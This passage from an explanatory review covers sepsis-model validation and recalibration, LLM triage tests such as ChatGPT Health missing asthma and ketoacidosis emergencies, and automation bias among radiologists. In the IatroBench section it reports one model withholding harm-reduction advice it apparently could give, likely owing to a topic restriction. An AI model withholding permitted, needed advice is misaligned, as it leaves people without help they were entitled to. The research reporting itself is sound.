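The largest independent test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026). They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 on its own past patients. To make the systems comparable, they chose a threshold for each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

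| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis patients excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if these count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better at all four systems and at every threshold, so the improvement came from the model. At Michigan, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, while version 1 had caught 33% at the same false alarm rate in the 2021 study. This comparison is approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included emergency visits.

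The last row is calculated from the published figures. On Epic's advice, the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because early scores are unreliable without one. Doctors probably already suspected an infection in many of these patients, so an alert might have added little. But at these thresholds, the software will catch fewer than 60% of all a hospital's sepsis patients.

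An update can also make an old threshold useless. Michigan had used a threshold of 6 with version 1, but Epic recommends 25 for an initial evaluation of version 2, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). At 25, the model would miss more than 40% of the study's sepsis patients at Michigan and fewer than 40% at Emory. Local tuning evidently did not make the same score mean the same thing at both sites.

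It is less clear how much the tuning itself helped. Wong and colleagues could not measure this because every system in their study had tuned the model. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version in a preprint covering 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. It had an AUC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a sensitivity of 62% and a false alarm rate of 12%, which is within the range of the tuned versions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 at another Boston-area health system, which had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why the model did as well there as in Epic's own tests. To measure the effect of tuning, a hospital would have to run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

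The mix of patients has a large effect on these AUCs. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients who were admitted, the AUC was only 0.75. Across all visits, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of visits. For admitted patients, the best-balanced threshold was 18, which caught 69% and flagged 36%.

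### Late alerts and muted alerts

Version 2 depends less on treatment that has already begun, but Dutta and colleagues' claim of no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis is too strong. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC for sepsis under the definition used in training fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when the cut-off was the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

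That definition, called Sepsis-3, may itself set the onset too late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The model's score in Dutta and colleagues' study typically reached a threshold of 9 at 3.4 hours before onset. Wong and colleagues' results are more favourable, with typical warnings 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, but these figures cover only the patients the model caught.

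Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend, but muting can also cause missed cases. Tuttle and colleagues assessed hourly how well the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours and found an AUC of 0.62. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one. They attribute the drop to false alarms early in the stay, which can silence alerts that patients need later. Retraining the model or lowering the threshold would not directly correct such misses, and a lower threshold could make them more common by triggering more early alerts.

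### The ladder of updates

A hospital or developer can try to improve a risk model by changing its threshold or by making one of several more extensive updates. These updates are easiest to describe for a logistic regression. Let *L* be the original model's log-odds for a patient, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted risk. The table assumes a model with 14 inputs.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Can patients change rank? |
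|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | *L* | only the threshold | no |
| New intercept | *a* + *L* | 1 | no |
| New intercept and slope | *a* + *bL* | 2 | no |
| Full refit | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄ | 15 | yes |

A new intercept raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, like the earlier correction for prevalence. A slope *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. With *a* = −0.05 and *b* = 0.8, a risk of 5% becomes about 8%, while a risk of 40% barely changes. A full refit re-estimates the weight of every input. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, calls updating the intercept and slope "recalibration", re-estimating the weights "revision", and adding new inputs "extension".

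The first three updates keep patients in the same order of predicted risk as long as *b* is positive. If a hospital uses a single threshold, lowering it would therefore catch any patient that recalibration could catch. Recalibration is still worthwhile if staff read the probabilities directly, or if the hospital sets its threshold by weighing the consequences of misses against those of false alarms. Only a refit or an extension could have picked out the sepsis patients whom version 1 scored like everyone else.

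*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates are difficult when the inputs have different effects in the new population. If a high lactate level predicts sepsis strongly in one hospital and weakly in another, no single intercept and slope can correct every patient's risk. It also repeats earlier advice to measure a model's performance on new data before changing it.

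### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A refitted model always fits the data used to refit it at least as well as the old one, even if the improvement is only chance. The closed testing procedure is a way to avoid larger updates than the data justify. It compares models by their log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to each patient's actual outcome. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between two models.

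Suppose a hospital has 5,000 recent patients, 400 of whom had sepsis, and a model with 14 inputs predicted sepsis in only about 5% of patients on average. These figures are invented.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Twice the gap to the refit | Limit at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1,246 | 92 | 25.0 |
| New intercept | −1,218 | 36 | 23.7 |
| New intercept and slope | −1,209 | 18 | 22.4 |
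| Full refit | −1,200 | | |

The limits come from the chi-squared distribution with 15, 14 and 13 degrees of freedom, the number of extra values that the refit estimates in each comparison. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compare the refit with the original model. If the statistic is below the limit, keep the original and stop. Here 92 exceeds 25.0, so some update is needed.
2. Compare the refit with the new intercept. If the statistic is below the limit, use the new intercept and stop. Here 36 exceeds 23.7.
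3. Compare the refit with the new intercept and slope. If the statistic is below the limit, use the new intercept and slope. Otherwise, use the refit. Here 18 is below 22.4, so the hospital keeps the old weights and changes only the intercept and slope.

The procedure stops at the first step unless the original model fits significantly worse, so the chance of changing a model that needs no change stays at about 5%. In the example, chance alone would produce a statistic of about 13 in the third step, so most of the refit's advantage is probably noise. The refitted model might well predict slightly worse than the recalibrated model on new patients.

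*Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applies this procedure to two models that predict death soon after catheter-based heart valve replacement, using Dutch registry data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to models with more than two possible outcomes. Version 2 of the sepsis model consists of decision trees, so the refit in the table does not apply to it directly, but a hospital can still recalibrate its output the same way.

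### How much data each update needs

The procedure is more likely to keep the original model when the sample is small. If the hospital had only 500 patients, 40 of them with sepsis, and the model were wrong in exactly the same way, the first statistic would average about 23. That is below the limit of 25.0, so the procedure would often leave the model unchanged. A separate test of the intercept alone would usually detect the problem, because its statistic would average about 6.5, above the limit of 3.8. A hospital with few cases should therefore compare the average predicted risk with the actual rate before accepting that no update is needed.

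A hospital can estimate the average risk to within about a third from 40 sepsis cases, and to within about a tenth from 400. Estimating the slope requires more data. In the example, the hospital can estimate it to within about 0.1 from 400 cases, but only to within about 0.3 from 40, which is too imprecise to distinguish 0.8 from 1. Choosing a threshold can take well over 100 cases, as in a subgroup audit, because the hospital has to estimate sensitivity.

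A full refit needs the most data, especially for a complex model. Version 2 uses 66 inputs. Its local training in Dutta and colleagues' study used 250,000 visits, which would include about 7,000 sepsis cases if sepsis was as common as in the later test. A small hospital would take many years to collect that many cases.

Closed testing is also limited as a check for missed cases, because it measures how well the probabilities fit across all patients. Five patients with an unusual form of sepsis will hardly affect the result, so the test could indicate that no update is needed even if the model misses all five.

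### Recalibrating or retraining over time

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compares fixed schedules with closed testing over 24 quarters. A team that refitted a 15-parameter model every quarter would estimate 360 numbers, compared with 24 if it updated only the intercept. Closed testing led to fewer updates than any fixed schedule. This reduces work and leaves fewer new versions to check, but doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

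Some models may need no update for a while. Dutta and colleagues tracked the AUC of the locally trained sepsis model every week from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. This suggests that the model ranked patients about as well throughout those six months, but not that it would do so for longer or after a change in laboratory equipment.

Retraining can also make predictions worse, and in the intensive-care experiments by Tan and colleagues, recalibration did not reliably correct this. By contrast, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model ranked patients better than version 1 at all four health systems, which recalibrating version 1 could not have achieved. But Epic had changed the type of model and its inputs as well as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show what effect refitting version 1 on newer records would have had.

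### When alerts change the records

Even a large set of recent records can bias a retrained model if its earlier alerts affected patients' outcomes. Suppose that 1,000 patients share a pattern of symptoms and that 300 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. The model correctly estimates their risk at 30%, the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, and the alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of the deteriorations. The records then contain only 150 cases of deterioration, or 15%. A model retrained on them will estimate the risk at 15% and stop raising alerts for such patients. Without early treatment, their rate of deterioration will return to 30%.

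Recalibration can fail for the same reason. If the alerts prevent many cases, a new intercept will lower the predicted risk for every patient, including those whose treatment the alerts never changed. Measured calibration could then improve just before the hospital starts to miss more patients.

With sepsis, alerts can also add cases to the records. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the record will then appear to confirm the alert. If the model doesn't flag a patient with sepsis and nobody treats them, they will be recorded as free of sepsis. Retraining on such records would teach the model to repeat the miss, as any other wrong label would.

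Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the diagnoses in their study and made the model look more accurate. They consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis was about as common as before and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. However, sepsis could have stayed about as common if extra diagnoses among flagged patients offset missed ones among the rest. And because the hospitals were already using version 1, the past records used to tune version 2 may reflect its alerts. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard solution. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

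Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently, so its scores could not affect treatment during their test. A hospital can do the same before it switches on a new model and keep the records from that period for later comparison. Once the alerts are on, it would help to record which patients were treated because of them, so that whoever retrains the model doesn't mistake a prevented case for a healthy patient.

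## Tests of language models used for diagnosis and triage

Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score, and the hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to a description of symptoms with advice in words. Its maker usually publishes no score or threshold, so nobody can look up how close a missed patient came to being flagged. But each model still has some tendency to send people to an emergency department or mention a rare disease, and this tendency works much like a threshold. Users can shift it by rewording the question, and companies can shift it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples) or by changing the hidden instructions that a product adds to every conversation.

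### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, judged the urgency of a patient's condition (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The service ran on GPT-5-mini at the time. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions, called vignettes, and presented each in 16 versions that differed in the patient's race, sex and circumstances. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide on the right advice: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

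The service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). But these responses cover only two illnesses. The service missed 28 of 32 asthma attacks and 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses about strokes and three other textbook conditions. The 52% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

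The published figures imply that all five missed cases of ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results. When the vignette described only symptoms, the service sent all 16 patients to the emergency department. The results confirmed the disease but were only mildly abnormal, and the service sometimes called them reassuring. In the asthma cases, the service pointed out that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of respiratory failure, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few extreme cases, but they did not test this, and a lack of medical knowledge would not easily explain why the service played down a warning sign it had identified.

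Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original test required models to answer with a letter from A to D and did not let them ask questions. In that format, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. They missed 50% when the team rewrote the vignettes in patients' language and allowed free answers, and 21% when it asked for a letter again. In free text, the models typically advised patients with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check them. Whether this advice misses the emergency depends on what the patient does next, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also judged the free answers,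 often scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours".

The correct answer is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases, but a physician who audited the replication disagreed about the asthma cases. One physician's opinion does not outweigh that of three who worked from guidelines, but without the asthma cases ChatGPT Health's miss rate would fall from 52% to 16%.

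### Missed emergencies against false alarms

Two further studies measured both kinds of error in newer models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. GPT-5.4 wrote these vignettes to match preset levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them. Both teams include Microsoft employees, and Weilnhammer and colleagues disclose that the company develops its own health chatbots.

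| Test | Models | Emergency vignettes and standard | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | 4, three physicians | 33 of 64 (52%) | About 10% of non-emergencies sent to emergency care |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free text | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | Same 4, rewritten | 50% | 12% of all answers too urgent, by any amount |
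| Yamin and colleagues | Other models, including Claude Fable 5 | Same 4 | 0–6% | 12–28% of non-emergencies sent to emergency care |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 28, levels set in advance | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 48% of patients who needed care within 24–48 hours sent to emergency care |

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 20 of them need emergency care. At ChatGPT Health's rates, the chatbot would send about 10 of the 20 to hospital, along with 98 people who didn't need to go. At the rates of the other models in Yamin and colleagues' test, it would send 19 or all 20, along with 118 to 274 people who didn't need to go. Finding nine or ten more emergencies would therefore mean between 20 and 180 more unnecessary visits. Many people would accept that for a life-threatening illness, but a crowded emergency department would have to handle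 the extra visits.

The chatbots made 786 errors on the psychiatric cases, rating the case too urgent in 763 and not urgent enough in 23. They ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. They reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so their stated confidence was no help in spotting them.

### Advice that leaves something out

Outside emergencies, a model can recognise the main problem and still omit a necessary test or treatment. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. At least two specialists and a third physician rated every plausible action for benefit and harm. The team later tested newer systems, and its main results cover 20 language models and four clinical products that search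 medical sources before answering.

In one benchmark of language models, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system reduced that risk by only about a third. The benchmark measures precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that experts considered appropriate, but not a false alarm rate. Nearly all systems did better on precision than on completeness.

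Many of the omissions in NOHARM concerned counselling or follow-up rather than a missed disease, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A model may also withhold advice that it could give. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about making a risky behaviour safer, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while four of the five other models scored 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2's high score looks more like the result of a restriction on the topic than a gap in knowledge, but the scores are not enough to confirm that.

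### Rare diseases

Tests of rare-disease systems usually measure whether the right diagnosis appears near the top of a list. Some older programs also give scores. For example, LIRICAL, which *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* uses for comparison, estimates how strongly each sign supports each disease and reports a probability. A hospital could set a threshold for this probability, but a language model's list only ranks the diagnoses.

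If every test patient has a rare disease, the test cannot show how often the model would suggest one to somebody with a common illness. Even a low rate matters when the disease is rare. Suppose a disease affects 10 people in 100,000, and a model suggests it for nine of them and for 1% of everyone else. The model would then suggest the disease to about 1,000 people without it, and fewer than one suggestion in 100 would be right. It may still be worth listing the disease for a doctor to consider, but ordering genetic tests for everyone who received the suggestion would be hard to justify.

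A model may also fail to name a rare disease because nobody has mentioned the symptom that would identify it. *HPOQuest* (2026) describes a system that chooses further questions about a patient's signs without additional training. The benefit depended on how informative the first symptoms were and on what the underlying model had already learned. Questions can therefore help a model choose between diseases it can recognise, but they are unlikely to help it identify a disease that was missing from its training.

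### Recognise, list and act

One way to separate these causes is to present the same patient in three new conversations:

1. Ask directly how likely it is that the patient has the disease.
2. Ask for a list of possible diagnoses without naming the disease.
3. Ask for advice as a patient or doctor would, and check whether the advice deals with the disease.

A model's answers can vary, so each step of a test needs several repetitions. Each step also needs similar patients without the disease, because a model that answers "likely" to every direct question is not distinguishing them from patients who have it.

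| Recognises | Lists | Acts | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Training-data gap, or too little information | More information, retrieval or further training |
| Yes | No | No | The disease does not come up unprompted | Further questions, or a request for rare causes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Too high a threshold for action, or a restriction | Different instructions |

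The sequence in the table is inferred from the studies described here. Each study supports one or two of the steps, but none establishes the whole sequence in the same patients.

The best evidence on the first step concerns urgency rather than diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and asked for its advice in a separate conversation. The models' probabilities, including GPT-5-mini's, ranked emergencies above other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. When they also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.94 for the models set to reason at length.

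Other researchers looked for the same information inside smaller models. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 cases that physicians had labelled. The model's answers caught 65 of 144 dangerous cases, with a false alarm rate of 16%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. This probably overstates how well the classifier detected danger, because physicians had written 132 of the dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only where a case came from would have an AUC of 0.83. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three small models. The signs of an emergency were clear while the model processed the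 case but weaker when it chose a letter as its answer. Both results show that the information was present, but not that the model would have used it if asked directly.

For the second step, the rare-disease rankings measure whether a model lists the right diagnosis. They do not show what it would then advise.

There is more evidence for the third. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer decisions, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of all cases, depending on the model. In the psychiatric test, chatbots often described a severe deterioration but advised less urgent care because the patient had no active suicidal intent or other standard warning sign. The asthma answers from ChatGPT Health follow the same pattern. However, a model's written reasoning is only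 indirect evidence of how it reached its decision, and a model can mention a step without judging it correct.

Yamin and colleagues used the models' probability estimates to infer how the models' decisions weighted missed emergencies against false alarms. By default, all the models gave more weight to missed emergencies. This complicates the researchers' own explanation, which attributes much of ChatGPT Health's miss rate to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. A model with this weighting can still miss many emergencies if it underestimates their probability, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. A lower decision threshold could also correct for underestimated probabilities, even though the weighting would not be the cause of those misses.

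### What retrieval, prompts and training achieved

The four products that search medical sources had the lowest rates of potential severe harm in NOHARM. Their makers also chose the underlying models and wrote the instructions, so retrieval may not be the only reason for the low rates. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that one such product, OpenEvidence, missed 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. It missed 25% in vignettes that gave only symptoms and none in those that included measurements. They do not report its false alarm rate.

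A simpler approach is to change the model's instructions. Yamin and colleagues told models in plain language how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. When told it was five or ten times worse, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold alone would normally have caused more false alarms, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates. On the broader set of emergencies, the gain was about 30% and unnecessary referrals rose slightly. Across all models, such instructions could raise sensitivity to nearly 100%, but false alarms increase at that level. Some small models hardly changed their decisions when they could not reason before answering, and Claude models changed theirs less than instructed.

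Asking for complete answers improved the general models in NOHARM but made the four search-based products worse. This suggests that some of the general models' omissions came from how they answered, not from what they had learned. In their replication of the ChatGPT Health test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked models to judge severity and urgency separately. GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90% of cases in this format, compared with 74% to 87% in the others, but the researchers ran this test only once.

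Weilnhammer and colleagues recalibrated the chatbots without changing the models, by mapping each chatbot's urgency levels to corrected levels. This improved accuracy without increasing missed emergencies, even when another model had reworded the patients' messages. The reworded messages still described the same vignettes, so the correction might not work as well for new patients.

There is less evidence on further training. Adding artificial case histories improved a specialised model's accuracy for the rarest diseases, as described earlier, but accuracy on rare-disease patients does not show how many false suggestions the model makes. The cancer study proposes training models to weigh the consequences of committing to a decision. It also found that models which committed more readily had a smaller gap between reasoning and decision, but often chose the wrong action. Basu and colleagues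 tried altering Qwen's internal numbers while it answered. Their best method corrected 19 of 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

### Written cases and short-lived versions

Vignettes give a model clear information that real patients may leave out or get wrong. Most of these tests also allow only one message, although 60% of the free-text answers in the replication gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used real emergency department conversations because most earlier studies had relied on simulated cases. Clinicians would still disagree about the right answer in real cases. When they rated the psychiatric vignettes, two of them chose the same level only 63% of the time.

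The tested systems also change quickly. By July 2026, Yamin and colleagues could no longer use the version of ChatGPT Health that had been tested in January, and OpenAI had not disclosed the system's instructions. In August, Weilnhammer and colleagues could not repeat six failed trials because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available on the service they had used in March. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) already tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

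Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families and found that the newer one was not always safer. The share of psychiatric emergencies caught rose by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by 3.6 points in the other. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so each rise or fall amounts to one or two patients.

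## Experiments and trials of human review

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the cases that a diagnostic system misses, but the clinician has often already seen the system's wrong answer. Researchers have measured how this affects readers by giving them the same images with and without that answer.

### A wrong "normal" on a chest X-ray

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read without AI results in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program with an AUC above 0.85.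 One of the investigators had actually chosen these answers and made them wrong for eight healthy patients and four patients with cancer.

The AI's answers were the same in all three sessions that used it, but the presentation differed. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed that someone would delete it. In the last session, the result again stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray marked "Abnormal".

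| | Cancers missed, of 4 marked "Normal" | 95% interval | False alarms, of 8 healthy marked "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 0.4–16.0% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 21.5–46.9% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 17.7–38.1% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 9.4–39.6% | 80.5% |

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. The rise in missed cancers was statistically significant in all three AI sessions. When the supposed program was right, however, the radiologists did better with it than without it.

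These percentages come from very few readings. The team excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story, so each figure for missed cancers represents five people reading four X-rays each. A single miss in 20 readings would be 5%, so the 2.7% is an estimate from a statistical model, not a simple count. The radiologists also had no side views or patient histories, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

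The effect of the presentation is less certain than the effect of the wrong answer. Keeping the result on file instead of deleting it made no significant difference to how many cancers the radiologists missed. They missed significantly fewer with the box, although it never appeared on the four X-rays because the supposed program had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice might also explain the improvement.

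### Cancers that a real program missed

The investigators in Rhode Island chose which cancers to mark "Normal", and a real program might have missed different ones. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the actual output of a Lunit program. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the program's marks. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (10 of 14) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

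The readers' eyes also rested on slightly fewer points per second when they read these cancers with AI (0.44 instead of 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the investigators concluded the readers had searched less and therefore overlooked lesions. A 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

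The set also contained 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked. Readers recalled fewer of these women in the second round, raising specificity in these cases from 21% to 39%, although simply following the AI would have led them to recall more. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would also account for some of the missed cancers. A second round without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the program.

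AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the investigators advised manufacturers to choose thresholds that minimize missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but to avoid increasing the number of marks. Readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. With a given model, the two aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to miss fewer cancers also produces more marks. The program already marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so meeting both aims would probably require a better model.

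### Experience, explanations and training

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40. Without a wrong suggestion, all groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would make in routine work, because few systems in use are wrong that often.

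Experience made an even larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but has no mark to check when the system misses a lesion. This may be why the experienced readers in England coped well with false marks and badly with missing ones.

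Explanations have a similar limitation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first interpreted X-rays alone, then saw an AI verdict and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These figures combine the effects of the verdict and the heatmap, so the heatmap may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent wrong verdicts from lowering accuracy. A missed case may have no heatmap, since products such as TRIA draw one only when the score exceeds the threshold. Sánchez adds that explanations computed after a prediction can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

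Training has not removed the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

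### Which arrangements can recover an AI miss

A hospital can choose who reads an image and when that person sees the AI result. To compare the options, take 100 cancers that an AI system has missed. Suppose that, as in the English study, a reader finds 71 of them without seeing the AI result and 39 after seeing it. If each of two readers finds a share *r* and their misses are unrelated, together they find

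1 − (1 − *r*)².

If the second reader misses exactly the same cancers as the first, the pair finds only *r*, the share that one reader finds alone. Real pairs fall in between, because faint tumours are hard for any reader to see.

| Arrangement | AI misses recovered, of 100 |
|---|---|
| A person reads only the cases that the AI flags | 0 |
| One reader sees the AI result from the start | 39 |
| Two readers both see the AI result from the start | 39–63 |
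| One reader decides first, then sees the AI result | up to 71 |
| One reader and the AI work separately, and a flag from either leads to a discussion | up to 71 |
| Two readers work without the AI result | 71–92 |

The numbers would probably be lower in routine screening, where cancers are rare and readers expect to find none. The table also leaves out cancers that the AI finds and people miss, so the last row isn't necessarily the best arrangement overall.

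The first row applies to the retinal clinic that Park and colleagues simulated. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pools studies of breast screening at several thresholds. At a low threshold, the AI flagged 72% of healthy cases and missed cancers in 0.02% of mammograms. At a high threshold, the figures were 11% and 0.12%. A programme in which people read only the mammograms flagged at the high threshold would save a great deal of work, but would leave roughly one cancer per 1,000 mammograms unseen by anyone.

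A reader who decides first can still withdraw a correct finding after seeing the AI result, as some participants did in the heatmap study. The same can happen in a discussion, which is why the figure is given as "up to 71". But readers do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader who saw an incorrect first opinion had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader), because the AI's threshold produced more false alarms.

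Having two readers is less useful if both see the same AI result. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested full double reading on the mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed it. They read the set without AI, then again six weeks later with scores and marks from a Lunit program.

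| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% (307 of 379) | 75% (284 of 379) | 69% |
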